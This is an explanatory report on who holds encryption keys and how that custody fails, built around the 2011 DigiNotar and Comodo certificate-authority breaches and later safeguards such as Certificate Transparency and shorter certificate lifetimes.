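# The people who hold encryption keys: certificate authorities, custodians and coercion

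## Which keys people hold and what each one opens

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects web browsing, bank transfers, private messages, stored files and software updates. The scrambling methods are public, but the key, a very large number, is kept secret. As van Oorschot explains in *Computer Security and the Internet* (2021), access to the decryption key controls access to the data. Guessing a modern key would take far longer than the sun will last, so anyone who wants the data without permission has reason to target the people and organisations that create, store, use and recover keys. This report calls them custodians, meaning any person or organisation able to use, copy, release or replace a key. Some custodians' keys open only one person's chat history, while others can let someone convincingly impersonate almost any website. Following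 the keys through one ordinary transaction shows why the range is so wide.

### One visit to a bank's website

When a customer types a bank's address into a browser, the browser and the bank's server share no secret yet. Everything they send crosses a network that strangers can watch and alter.

The oldest kind of encryption, called symmetric, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If E is the encrypting method, D the decrypting method and k the key, then a message m becomes c = E(k, m), and m = D(k, c) recovers it. The sender and recipient both need k, and they cannot send it openly. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The private key is a secret number that lets its holder decrypt messages or sign data. The holder can share the public key with anyone, because nobody can work out the private key from it. A stranger can encrypt a message with a bank's public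 key, and only the bank's private key will decrypt it. To sign a message, the bank computes a digital signature from the message and its private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

All of this depends on the customer having the right public key. An attacker who substitutes their own public key for the bank's can read whatever the customer encrypts with it. A certificate guards against this. It is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a website's. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust to sign certificates. Before signing, the CA should test that the applicant knows the matching private key and controls the name. For the cheapest grade of certificate, the CA doesn't check whether the applicant is really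 a bank, and van Oorschot notes that the test of the name is minimal and often automatic. For example, the applicant may answer an email sent to the domain, or publish a string chosen by the CA in the domain's records in the DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses.

CAs rarely sign website certificates with their most important key, the root key. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, keeps its root keys offline and uses them to sign intermediate certificates. It issues website certificates from four intermediates in active rotation. The bank's server sends the browser its own certificate and the intermediate. The browser uses the intermediate's public key to check the bank's certificate, then the root's public key to check the intermediate. It finds the root on a list that came with the browser or the operating system. It also checks the dates on each certificate and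 any limits on what the key may sign, and compares the name in the bank's certificate with the name in the address bar. A typical browser accepts between 50 and 150 root CAs, according to Barking Iguana's *How Certificates Work* (2026). Teams at Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft, known as root programs, decide which CAs get onto these lists.

Any CA can issue a certificate for any domain, which van Oorschot calls a base design flaw. Even if a bank deals only with the most careful CA, its customers' browsers will still accept a certificate in the bank's name from the most careless one. A study from March 2013 found 1,832 signing certificates that browsers trusted, including both roots and intermediates, associated with 683 organisations in 57 countries.

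With the chain in place, the two machines agree on keys for the visit. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the steps for TLS, the protocol that secures traffic between browsers and websites. The browser and server each generate a temporary private number and send the other a public value computed from it. In the classic Diffie-Hellman method, the browser picks a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the server picks b and sends gᵇ mod p, where g and p are public. Both can then compute gᵃᵇ mod p, but an eavesdropper who has copied both messages cannot feasibly do so. The machines use that shared secret to derive session keys, which are symmetric keys that encrypt the rest of the visit.

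The server must still prove that it belongs to the bank, so it sends its certificate and uses the bank's private key to sign the messages exchanged so far. The browser checks that signature with the public key in the certificate. During the visit, the bank uses this long-term key only for signing, never to encrypt the customer's password or balance.

### What a stolen key opens, and from when

Someone who steals the bank's private key can pose as the bank, but must first direct customers to their own machine by tampering with the DNS or controlling a point on the network path. The browser then finds a genuine certificate and a correct signature, and raises no warning. Rescorla states that TLS offers no security for connections made after a long-term key is stolen. The danger lasts until the certificate expires or the CA revokes it. Revocation is a weak remedy because browsers that cannot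 reach the revocation service commonly continue as if the check had succeeded.

A thief who records encrypted visits to a bank's website and later steals the bank's private key cannot use it to decrypt them. The key only signed those connections, and the session keys that encrypted them came from temporary numbers that both machines have since deleted. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy. It also protects new connections from a thief who only listens. The thief has to intercept each connection and impersonate the bank to use the stolen key, which is more work and easier to notice.

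Older systems lacked this protection. TLS and its predecessor SSL at first used only a method in which the browser chose the secret and sent it encrypted under the server's public key. An adversary who recorded traffic and later obtained the server's private key could read all of it, as Ristić describes in *Bulletproof TLS Guide*. *NULL Encryption and Key Exchange Without Forward Secrecy are Discouraged* (Preuß Mattsson, 2023) links this kind of key exchange to reported cases of mass surveillance using stolen keys. TLS 1.3 removed the method, but servers that still accept it remain exposed, and one optional mode of TLS 1.3 gives up forward secrecy by relying on a previously shared key alone. The protection also holds only if both machines erase their temporary secrets, because any that a server keeps are in effect additional long-term keys that someone could steal.

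Stored data cannot have forward secrecy in the same way. The owner of an encrypted disk or backup has to be able to read it months or years later, so the key must last as long as the data. Anyone who gets both the key and the data can read everything, including the oldest files. Encrypted email works similarly, because the recipient's long-term private key opens every old message that senders encrypted to it. People often lock such a key with a password, but a thief who has copied the locked file can keep trying passwords for as long as they like. The key to the bank's database, or to last night's backup, opens all the stored balances and payments that travelled through those forward-secret sessions.

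### Who holds which key

| Custodian | What they control | What misuse yields | How many victims it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA staff | Keys that sign certificates | A certificate for almost any website, tied to the attacker's own key | Potentially the visitors of any site, in every browser that accepts the CA |
| Domain registries | The master DNS records for an ending such as .de, and the keys that sign them | Diverted traffic, and new certificates for the diverted names | Every domain under the ending, up to many millions |
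| Cloud administrators | Customers' stored keys and passwords, or the machines that use them | Customers' data, and the power to act in their name | From a few customers to all of them, plus those customers' own users |
| Support agents | Usually no key, but the power to reset an account | Control of the account and of any keys it governs | One account per reset, though the account may run a busy website |
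| Software maintainers | Keys and passwords that sign or publish updates | Hostile code inside a genuine update | Everyone who installs the update |
| Individual owners | Keys on their own phone, laptop or wallet device | That person's messages, files or money | One person and their correspondents |

CAs have the widest reach. The certificate system affects billions of users and millions of websites, according to *WebPKI and governance of Trust* (2023). A CA's size has little to do with the damage it can do. The security practitioner Ryan Hurst points out on the blog Unmitigated Risk that an adversary needs only a small CA with poor controls that some systems still trust. Hurst cites Fina, a CA that issued certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without involving Cloudflare, which runs the DNS service there.

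A registry controls the directory of domains under its ending, though it holds no bank's private key. A CA tests for control of that directory before it signs a certificate. In May 2026 the registry for Germany's .de, which has some 17.9 million domains, accidentally botched a key replacement, and many internet providers treated the entire ending as bogus, as Murphy (2026) reported in *DNSSEC claims another registry victim*. That autumn, attackers hijacked domains under the endings of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* counts the false certificates that later appeared in public logs. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how the company blocked them in its browser and worked with the CAs to revoke them.

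Intruders may get into a cloud company through one employee's account. Vercel, which hosts websites, disclosed in April 2026 that intruders had reached some customers' credentials. ForkLog's *eth.limo regains domain control after EasyDNS breach* (2026) reports the chief executive's account that they first broke into an outside AI tool an employee used, and from there got into the company's Google Workspace account and internal systems.

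In a help-desk case the same weekend, attackers deceived EasyDNS, a company that registers domain names, and took control of eth.limo, a gateway to websites named on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Parameter, they changed the site's DNS settings twice before its owners regained access. The operators' *Eth.limo DNS hijack post-mortem* (2026) reports no sign that the attackers had obtained a valid certificate, without which visitors' browsers would have shown warnings. Eth.limo then moved to a registrar whose support staff cannot recover accounts, which removes support staff as a custodian. Support agents can also be AI systems. Risky Bulletin's *A tenth of all new domains last year were malicious* (2026) reported that hackers had taken over Instagram accounts with Meta's own AI. It also reported a compromise of software packages that Red Hat publishes for other programmers to build on.

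Individual owners are the easiest custodians to approach, but an attacker gains the least from each one. In March 2026 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a campaign, linked to Russian intelligence, against users of Signal and other messaging apps. It targeted officials, soldiers and journalists, among others, and took over thousands of accounts, according to a summary by DigiCert (2026). The attackers used phishing, messages that trick people into handing over access, and did not attack the apps' encryption. Phishing has to succeed against each person separately, a limit that does not apply to an attacker who controls a registry or a CA.

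### Taking the key, or just using it

Extraction means copying a key from its custodian. The thief can then use the key anywhere while it remains valid, without the use appearing in the custodian's records. Many custodians guard against extraction with hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key internally without revealing it. But the device still has to sign or decrypt what the computers around it submit, so an attacker who controls those computers can submit requests too. This is called misuse in place, because the attacker makes the custodian's system use the key without the key leaving it.

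Attackers can often get what they want by using a key where it is stored, without copying it, because they can take away what it produces. Early cryptocurrency exchanges kept "hot wallets", keys on connected systems that signed everyday payments. In Unmitigated Risk, Hurst traces many of that era's big thefts to attackers who used those wallets as signing oracles, machines that sign whatever reaches them. A signed payment moves the money even if the thief never sees the key. Similarly, someone who gets a company's system to decrypt its archive for one afternoon keeps the readable copy after the company locks them out.

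Certificates suit this kind of attack especially well. The attacker makes a new key pair instead of stealing the bank's, and needs one signature from a CA to attach the bank's name to it. The certificate then works without further access to the CA. Krebs on Security (2019) documented attackers who changed the DNS records of mail systems at Lebanon's finance ministry and Egypt's petroleum ministry, among others, and then obtained genuine certificates for hijacked domains, sometimes within hours. They didn't need to break into the CAs because they controlled the records that the CAs consulted.

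Extracting a key still has advantages over misusing it in place, which requires the attacker to keep or regain access for every new signature and can leave a trace with each request. Rescorla makes a similar distinction within a single TLS connection. An eavesdropper who steals one traffic key can read everything that follows until the two machines run a fresh key exchange, so frequent exchanges force the eavesdropper to keep stealing keys. A copied key is therefore most useful to an attacker when it has years left to run and many future uses, as a CA's root key does.

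### How custody fails

Custody fails in five ways: intrusion, betrayal, deception, legal order and violence. Intrusion means breaking into the custodian's computers or premises without help from anyone inside. The industry has spent heavily on protecting the premises. In the 1990s Hurst consulted for DigiNotar, a Dutch CA whose data centre was still surrounded by concrete anti-tank obstacles from the Second World War. He argues in Unmitigated Risk that CA keys are less likely to be carried out of the building than to be compromised by an outside attack over the network.

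In the other four cases, a person with legitimate access opens the lock, so making it stronger does little. A custodian who betrays the trust does so knowingly, and may act for money, out of conviction or because someone planted them in the job. A deceived custodian believes the request is genuine, as at EasyDNS. A custodian under a legal order knows exactly who is asking and may have no lawful way to refuse. Van Oorschot describes "compelled certificate" attacks, in which an authority coerces a CA into issuing an intermediate certificate, whose holder can then produce certificates for any website and read visitors' traffic in transit. Attackers can also use or threaten violence against the custodian or their family, and the person who gives way may be the only one who knows anything has happened.

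## The DigiNotar break-in of 2011

An intruder broke into DigiNotar, the Dutch CA behind the anti-tank obstacles, over the network. The company had begun in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries, and website certificates were a small part of its business. *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), a statement from its parent company VASCO, reports that they brought in under €100,000 in the first half of 2011. That August, someone used one false DigiNotar certificate to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran, and by late September DigiNotar was bankrupt.

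Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues at the security company Fox-IT reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip* (2012). Fox-IT copied the disks of 265 DigiNotar systems. The report uses "the intruder" for what may have been one person or several.

### A partner's password at Comodo

Comodo, a larger CA, had suffered a related attack in March. It let outside partners, known as registration authorities, order certificates through accounts on its system. On 15 March an intruder logged in with one partner's username and password and ordered nine certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla's site for browser add-ons. The Green Sheet's *Comodo compromise draws swift response* (2011) places the partner in southern Europe. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the intruder compromised neither the company's CA systems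 nor the keys in its hardware security modules.

An internal check caught the orders almost at once. Comodo revoked all nine certificates and warned the browser makers. It could confirm only that the intruder had received one of them.

Mozilla objected in *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) that Comodo had trusted partners whose network security it did not oversee. Comodo had also signed the certificates directly from a root, without an intermediate, which left Mozilla fewer ways to block them. Mozilla wrote their individual serial numbers into Firefox and told the public nothing until the update shipped on 22 March. It later called that silence the wrong decision.

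### From a web server to the signing machines

DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a room that staff entered by passing through interlocking doors, then using a hand scanner and a PIN. A second employee had to approve each ordinary certificate request. The company had divided its network into 24 segments, and the one that held the CA servers had no direct connection to the internet. This was good practice in principle, but the firewall between the segments had many exceptions.

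The intruder got in on 17 June 2011 through two public web servers running outdated software with known flaws. One of them held a password for a database in the office network, and the firewall let the server connect to it. The intruder then moved from machine to machine, using the web servers to carry files in and out, and reached the network segment containing the CA servers on 1 July. How the intruder crossed into that segment is still unclear, because Fox-IT never examined the workstation where the first traces appeared.

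All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator account gave access to all of them. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), adds that the account's password was weak enough to find by trial and error, and that the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software. Hoogstraaten and colleagues conclude that the intruder compromised all eight CA servers, though their list of machines with identified traces of the intruder includes only six.

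The intruder needed nine more days to get the servers to sign a false certificate. The first attempts, on 2 July, failed, and the intruder spent another week experimenting with the CA software. The servers signed the first false certificate at 13:05 on Sunday 10 July, for *.google.com, where the asterisk stands for any Google subdomain, such as Gmail's. By midnight there were 283 false certificates. Two more batches of 124 each, on 18 and 20 July, brought the total that Fox-IT could identify to 531.

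Of these, 344 carried website names, including those of Facebook, Skype, the anonymity network Tor, the CIA and Mossad. The other 187 imitated the names of root CAs, but none of the certificates that Fox-IT recovered had the marking needed to sign other certificates. One script on a CA server included a boastful message with a Persian phrase that supposedly means "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same phrase had turned up after the Comodo breach.

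DigiNotar had a routine test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its business records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it flagged certificates that had no matching record. They revoked 332 in three batches by 27 July and hired an outside security firm. On 28 July they found that someone at an Iranian address had been checking the validity of a false certificate. At the end of July the company still believed it had contained the incident, and it did not make the break-in public.

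### The interception in Iran

DigiNotar's staff had missed a *.google.com certificate issued on the evening of 10 July. Its serial number remained only in a deleted database file on the server. From 4 August, an attacker used the certificate to impersonate Google on a large scale.

Browsers can check with a CA whether it has revoked a certificate, and DigiNotar's log of these checks indicates the scale of the attack. Its server returned "good" for any serial number it had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of, as the standard then prescribed. It returned "good" for the false Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different addresses. The number of addresses is a very rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never checked. About 95% of the checks came from Iran. A sample of the rest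 came mainly from Tor, proxies and virtual private networks, which relay their users' traffic through other countries, so the attack was aimed almost entirely at people in Iran.

The attacker also had to steer those people away from the real Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the most likely method was DNS cache poisoning. DNS servers store recent answers for a limited time, and an attacker who floods one with forged replies may get it to store a false address, which sends its users to the wrong machine until the entry expires. That would explain why the queries rose and fell so abruptly, and why people on foreign relays were caught too. The attacker could read victims' email and copy their passwords or the cookies that kept them signed in. The attacker could also use a victim's mailbox to reset their passwords at Facebook or Twitter.

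On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites and had rejected one, though it came from a CA that Chrome trusted. The next day, Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) described DigiNotar as a CA that should not issue certificates for Google. DigiNotar's staff searched their software for the certificate and couldn't find it, so they had to create another certificate with the same serial number and revoke that one.

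Several traces lead to Iran. The intruder normally connected through relays elsewhere, but once forgot to on 24 July and exposed the address of a DSL subscriber in Iran for a few seconds. Someone had also tested a false Yahoo certificate from that address. These traces do not establish who the intruder was working for. Comodo had decided in March that a state was probably behind the attack on its partner, partly because the certificates were useless to anyone without control of the DNS. That argument is weaker for DigiNotar, since an outsider can poison DNS caches without running any DNS servers. Poisoning them across 143 networks for more than three weeks would still take considerable resources.

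### Signing with keys locked in hardware

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), but the intruder did not need to extract them to misuse them. An authorised employee activated a key by inserting a smartcard into the HSM and entering a PIN. After that, the CA software could get signatures from the HSM with no further human step. The second employee gave approval in a separate business system, before a request reached the CA server, so an intruder who controlled that server could skip the approval.

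It was therefore important to know which keys had been active in July, but DigiNotar had no records of when its staff had inserted or removed the smartcards. The HSM also erased its own log whenever it was switched off. The manufacturer recommended sending the log to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so.

Fox-IT found indirect evidence of active keys in the revocation lists. A CA regularly publishes a list of the certificates it has cancelled, signed to prevent forgery, and it can sign the list only while its key is active. Logs on six of the eight servers showed the software producing these lists automatically for 62 CAs in all, 27 of them on the test server. Some keys had therefore been active continuously and could have been used to sign whatever the server sent.

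Fox-IT cleared only one CA, which served electronic payments in shops. The CA's smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout the break-in, and its server's log showed no activity between 17 June and 22 July. The intruder had also been on that server, so Fox-IT's finding depends heavily on DigiNotar's claim about the vault.

### Evidence stored on the compromised servers

DigiNotar kept the CA software's logs on the CA servers, where the intruder had full administrator rights. An entry for a false certificate was a sign that the intruder had issued one, but there could have been others with no entry. On the server that issued government certificates, someone turned logging off for eight hours, starting at 02:13 on 2 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that an intruder could also have backed up the database and logs, issued certificates, and then restored the backup, leaving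 no trace.

The figure of 531 is therefore a minimum. Investigators recognised those certificates by their conspicuous names and could have missed a false one in the name of an ordinary Dutch firm. For 198 of the 531, they had only a log entry, without a copy of the certificate or the serial number a CA needs to revoke it. They also recovered 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, two of them on the government server. Some might have come from software errors or abandoned requests, but the Google certificate's number had been among the unexplained ones.

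Certificates dated before the break-in could not be trusted either, because the CA software may have been able to copy an old certificate with the same serial number and dates, changing only the key. Someone checking a certificate dated 2010 then could not tell whether DigiNotar had issued it that year or the intruder had made it in July 2011.

Prins had reported that the government server's logs passed their integrity check and that Fox-IT had no proof of any false government certificate. But internet standards require a CA to revoke its certificates even if it only suspects a compromise, and DigiNotar could not rule one out.

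### The Dutch state takes over

DigiNotar also issued certificates under the Dutch state's root. Citizens and officials relied on them for logging in to government services, and for the vehicle and property registers. On 30 August VASCO said this business was "completely unaffected". The Dutch government's computer emergency team agreed, and Mozilla exempted these certificates from its ban at the team's request.

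On 2 September Fox-IT found that the intruder had breached the government server. According to van der Meulen's *DigiNotar* (2013), the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, held an emergency press conference in the middle of that night. The government withdrew its trust in every DigiNotar certificate, and a director acting for the state took over the company's operations. Donner told citizens not to log in to government sites until the sites had new certificates, according to Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad*. Van der Meulen calls the episode the country's first digital disaster and blames poor oversight, little awareness of the risk and no effective plan for limiting the damage.

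Mozilla dropped the exemption and removed DigiNotar permanently. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons: the company had known of false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody could say how many existed, and attackers were already using them. Comodo, by contrast, had contained its incident and reported it immediately, Mozilla said. After removing the root alone, browsers might still accept DigiNotar's certificates if another CA had also signed for it, so Mozilla extended the ban to the intermediates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates*. Google permanently blocked all DigiNotar certificates in Chrome, The Register (2011) reported.

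The regulator OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures on 14 September. A court in Haarlem declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post. VASCO, which had at first expected a minimal impact, later estimated its losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million. Some of DigiNotar's certificates lasted beyond the bankruptcy, the government ones until 28 September and most of the others until 1 November. The tax administration accepted the remaining risk and kept using its own certificates for longer.

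Comodo's prompt reporting is a good reason to treat it more gently, but a CA's size also limits what a browser maker can do. Mozilla had worried in March that telling users to distrust Comodo could break a significant part of the legitimate web. In September the same hacker claimed to have broken into several other CAs, including GlobalSign. In a mailing list post, *DigiNotar Certificate Hierarchy*, Gutmann (2011) remarked that some of these were in the too-big-to-fail class. The threat of removal is strongest for small CAs, because removing one inconveniences fewer people.

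### Any CA, any name

Google had not asked DigiNotar for a certificate, but any certificate authority could issue one for any domain. Users of the largest sites therefore depended on a company that earned less than €100,000 in six months from issuing certificates for websites.

A short calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of CAs. Suppose that each of N CAs has the same chance p of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent. One CA gets through the year with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

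1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a browser accepts 100 CAs, which is within the typical range, and each has an illustrative 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Each CA would fail once in 200 years on average, but the chance of at least one failure over a decade is more than 99%.

A bank gains almost nothing by choosing a better CA. If one of the hundred CAs became perfectly secure, the chance of at least one failure in a year would fall from 39.4% to 39.1%. Halving either every CA's failure rate or the number of CAs would lower it to 22%. The weakest CAs contribute most of the risk. If ninety CAs had a 0.1% chance of failure and ten had a 4.1% chance, the average would still be 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten weak CAs failed in a year would be 34%.

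Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. CAs can share software and attackers, so their failures tend to come together. If p is 0.1% in nine years out of ten and 4.1% in the tenth, when someone finds a flaw in a product that many CAs use, the average is again 0.5%. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is now only about 18%, but in the bad year about four CAs fail. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often a year will include a failure and understates how many CAs can fail in the same year. Mozilla had reason to fear such a bad year in September 2011. After the hacker's boasts, it told every CA in its program to check its systems, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Demands All CAs Audit Security in Light of DigiNotar SSL Breach* (2011).

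Attackers also choose their targets, and someone who fails at one CA can try the next. If the shared phrase is genuine, the DigiNotar intruder had broken into Comodo's partner three months earlier. The chance p therefore depends on how hard attackers are trying, which no historical average captures. Even N is hard to count. Comodo's failure began at a partner that was not a CA, while DigiNotar ran dozens of nominally separate CAs on eight servers under one administrator account.

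The formula also leaves out how long each failure lasts. Comodo revoked its false certificates almost at once, while DigiNotar's Google certificate stayed valid for seven weeks. Browsers did not yet require CAs to list the certificates they issued in public logs, and a check that Chrome made for Google's sites exposed the false one. An Iranian user whose browser received one of the false Yahoo or Skype certificates would probably have seen no warning.

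## Checks on certificate authorities since 2011

If someone obtained a false Yahoo or Skype certificate today, most browsers would reject it unless it carried proof that the CA had submitted it to a public log. This system, Certificate Transparency (CT), is the biggest change since the DigiNotar break-in. Browser makers and CAs have also tightened the tests required before a CA issues a certificate, shortened certificates' lives and found faster ways to block bad ones. Two recent cases strained these checks. In one, a small CA issued certificates for an address that Cloudflare uses. In the other, attackers took over three national domain registries.

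### Certificate Transparency

Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, describes the procedure in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025). The CA first creates a precertificate, which contains the details of the certificate it intends to issue, and submits it to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt. The CA embeds the receipts in the finished certificate and gives it to the website's operator. When someone visits the site, the browser checks for receipts from logs it recognises and shows an error page if there are too few.

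The browser does not contact the logs during the visit. It relies on their signatures, and a receipt is really a promise to publish the entry soon, usually within a day. A dishonest log, or one that an intruder controls, might break the promise or later delete an embarrassing entry. To make deletion detectable, each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. The tree depends on a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. A log with four certificates, c₁ to c₄, computes a fingerprint for each:

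h₁ = H(c₁), h₂ = H(c₂), h₃ = H(c₃), h₄ = H(c₄)

It then combines them in pairs until one remains:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), t = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The log signs t, the fingerprint at the top of the tree, and publishes it. Removing or altering c₂ later would change h₂, h₁₂ and t, so anyone who kept the old signed t could prove that the log had rewritten its history. The log can also prove that it contains c₂ without sending the other certificates. It supplies h₁ and h₃₄, and the person checking computes h₂, h₁₂ and t, then compares t with the signed value. A log with a billion entries needs only about 30 fingerprints for such a proof, because each one covers half of the remaining tree. A similar proof shows that today's larger tree still contains all of yesterday's.

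A log could still show one tree to the public and a different one to a victim. Outsiders can detect this by comparing the signed values they receive, and requiring receipts from several logs forces an attacker to corrupt more than one.

The logs record certificates without checking whether they are genuine. Domain owners have to check, usually through a monitoring service that downloads new entries and alerts them when one contains their domain. SSLMate's database of the logs takes up 51 terabytes, so few owners could monitor the logs themselves. The alert arrives after the attacker already has the certificate, so CT detects false certificates but does not prevent them, although the near certainty of exposure may deter some attackers. Hurst writes in Unmitigated Risk that the monitoring also depends on a small community of volunteers, and that the logs and monitors are too few and too poorly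 funded.

The logs are also incomplete because, as Ayer explains, CAs are free to issue unlogged certificates, which fail in browsers that enforce CT. Some customers prefer these because they keep the names of internal systems private. Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing CT when they are 70 days out of date, and much software outside browsers, including many mail servers, scripts and connected devices, never checks for receipts. An intruder with DigiNotar-style control of a CA's servers could make an unlogged certificate and use it against such software. Someone who deceives an honest CA into issuing a certificate usually cannot, because the CA routinely logs it.

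Let's Encrypt plans to close this gap with Merkle Tree Certificates, a format in which a certificate cannot exist outside a published tree. CAs can easily make mistakes even with the present system. In December 2025 Ayer found 16 CAs issuing certificates that some or all of the main browsers would reject, mostly because the CAs had used logs those browsers did not yet fully accept.

### Harder to get, quicker to expire

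A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record lets a domain owner limit which CAs may issue certificates for the domain. The owner publishes the record in the DNS, and every CA must check for it before signing and refuse to issue if the record names only other CAs. A stricter version also specifies the owner's account at the chosen CA, which stops the CA's other customers from getting a certificate for the domain. CAA reduces the danger that any CA can issue for any name, but only if the CA obeys the record. The DigiNotar intruder bypassed the company's approval system and could have bypassed this check too.

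CAs have also strengthened the test of whether an applicant controls a domain. An attacker who diverts internet traffic close to a CA can answer the test in the owner's place, so CAs now repeat it from several places on the internet and refuse to issue a certificate if too many of the results disagree. Let's Encrypt has announced two more locations for its tests. Repeating the test works well against a local diversion, which affects only some of the locations, but it fails if the attacker has changed the domain's official DNS records, because every location then receives the same false answer.

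Shorter lifetimes reduce the harm from certificates that get past these tests, even in software that checks expiry dates but never checks for revocation. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of CAs and browser makers, approved a schedule that cuts the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Hurst lists the dates in Unmitigated Risk (2025). The schedule also limits how long a CA can rely on an old domain test to issue new certificates, as The Hacker News explained in an article reprinted in *Hackers hijack .gh registries* (2026).

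| From | Maximum certificate lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain test | Longest possible exposure from one false test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The last column adds the two limits because an attacker who passes a test once can request another certificate on the last day the CA accepts the result, then use that certificate until it expires. Cutting the reuse period therefore matters as much as cutting the lifetime. Some CAs are well ahead of the schedule. Let's Encrypt, for example, reuses a test for 30 days and plans to reduce this to seven hours by 2028.

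Revocation should end the exposure sooner, but an attacker who controls a victim's connection can block the browser's query to the CA. Browser makers get around this by sending out lists of blocked certificates, which the browser checks locally. Chrome's lists, called CRLSets, can block a certificate in an emergency without a new browser release, which Mozilla needed after the Comodo attack. A browser's list protects only that browser's users, and only against false certificates the maker already knows about.

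### Removing a CA from the list

Root programs can also stop trusting a CA altogether, as they did with DigiNotar. In Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust*, Hurst counted 14 such events between 2011 and 2024. He gives an average of one every 1.23 years, although 14 events over that period come to about one a year. The count also depends on what qualifies. Hurst treats WoSign and StartCom as a single event, and includes a French government CA even though Google withdrew trust from only one of its intermediates.

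DigiNotar is the only case on the list that Hurst labels a security breach. Most of the others lost trust because they issued certificates improperly, broke industry rules or handled complaints badly. WoSign and StartCom backdated certificates and lied about it. TrustCor was removed because it had links to companies with ties to US intelligence and did not answer questions about them satisfactorily.

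Hurst's newer count, in Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, has 16 events. The count is part of a public database that combines 1,690 compliance incidents from Mozilla's bug tracker, covering 2014 to 2025, with the history of distrust decisions and data on CAs and their certificates. Failures to follow rules and procedures contributed to 14 of the 16 events. In 10 of them the CA had a documented pattern of earlier incidents, and the median time from first incident to distrust was 3.2 years. Hurst acknowledges that the tracker misses undisclosed incidents and that classifying a CA's behaviour involves judgement.

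Distrust works mainly by giving CAs a strong reason to fix their faults, but browsers go on accepting a weak CA's certificates for years while complaints accumulate. During that time, as Hurst points out in Unmitigated Risk, an adversary can search the CT logs for CAs with a history of mistakes and choose the weakest.

According to the Observatory data, CAs detected only 9% of the incidents themselves, while root programs found 52% and outside automated tools 14%. Root programs have also engaged with a smaller share of incidents as the number has grown. Mozilla engaged with 79% in 2017 but only 8% in 2025, when Chrome covered 18%. Most incidents are fairly mundane. In *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, Ben Wilson of Mozilla reviewed 141 reports and found mainly faulty disclosures and badly designed automation, with little sign of recklessness.

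In 2011 it was doubtful whether browser makers could remove a large CA without causing too much disruption. Google showed in 2017 that it was possible by removing Symantec, though it did so gradually because millions of websites used Symantec's certificates. SSLMate attributes Symantec's downfall partly to its letting resellers check who controlled a domain, a practice Comodo had given up after its own break-in in 2011.

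Browser makers may find governments harder to overrule. Hurst warns that the EU's eIDAS 2.0 rules oblige browsers to recognise certificate authorities that member states approve. In 2025 browser makers were still negotiating to keep this recognition separate from the trust they give to ordinary website certificates.

### False certificates for 1.1.1.1

On 3 September 2025 someone reported to a Mozilla mailing list that Fina, a small Croatian CA, had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Two of them dated from May and were still valid. In a post on Unmitigated Risk that day, Hurst described a recurring pattern of such certificates from Fina in the CT logs and thought an accident was more likely than an attack. He noted that a certificate does not show how its holder has used it.

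To exploit one of these certificates, an attacker would also have had to divert traffic meant for 1.1.1.1, for instance by announcing false routes to other networks. Hurst says this happens regularly, often with state backing. The attacker could then have read the victims' DNS queries and sent false answers. A browser sent to a fake bank would still have required a certificate in the bank's name, so Hurst goes too far in warning that the attacker would also have gained control over victims' secure web sessions.

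CT logs recorded the two certificates. Cloudflare runs its own monitoring service for the logs, but there was no visible response, and the certificates stayed valid for more than three months. Hurst suggests that monitors may pay too little attention to certificates for numerical addresses. The other checks offered little protection. CAA records apply to domain names, not numerical addresses, and testing an applicant from several locations achieves nothing if the CA skips the test or ignores the result.

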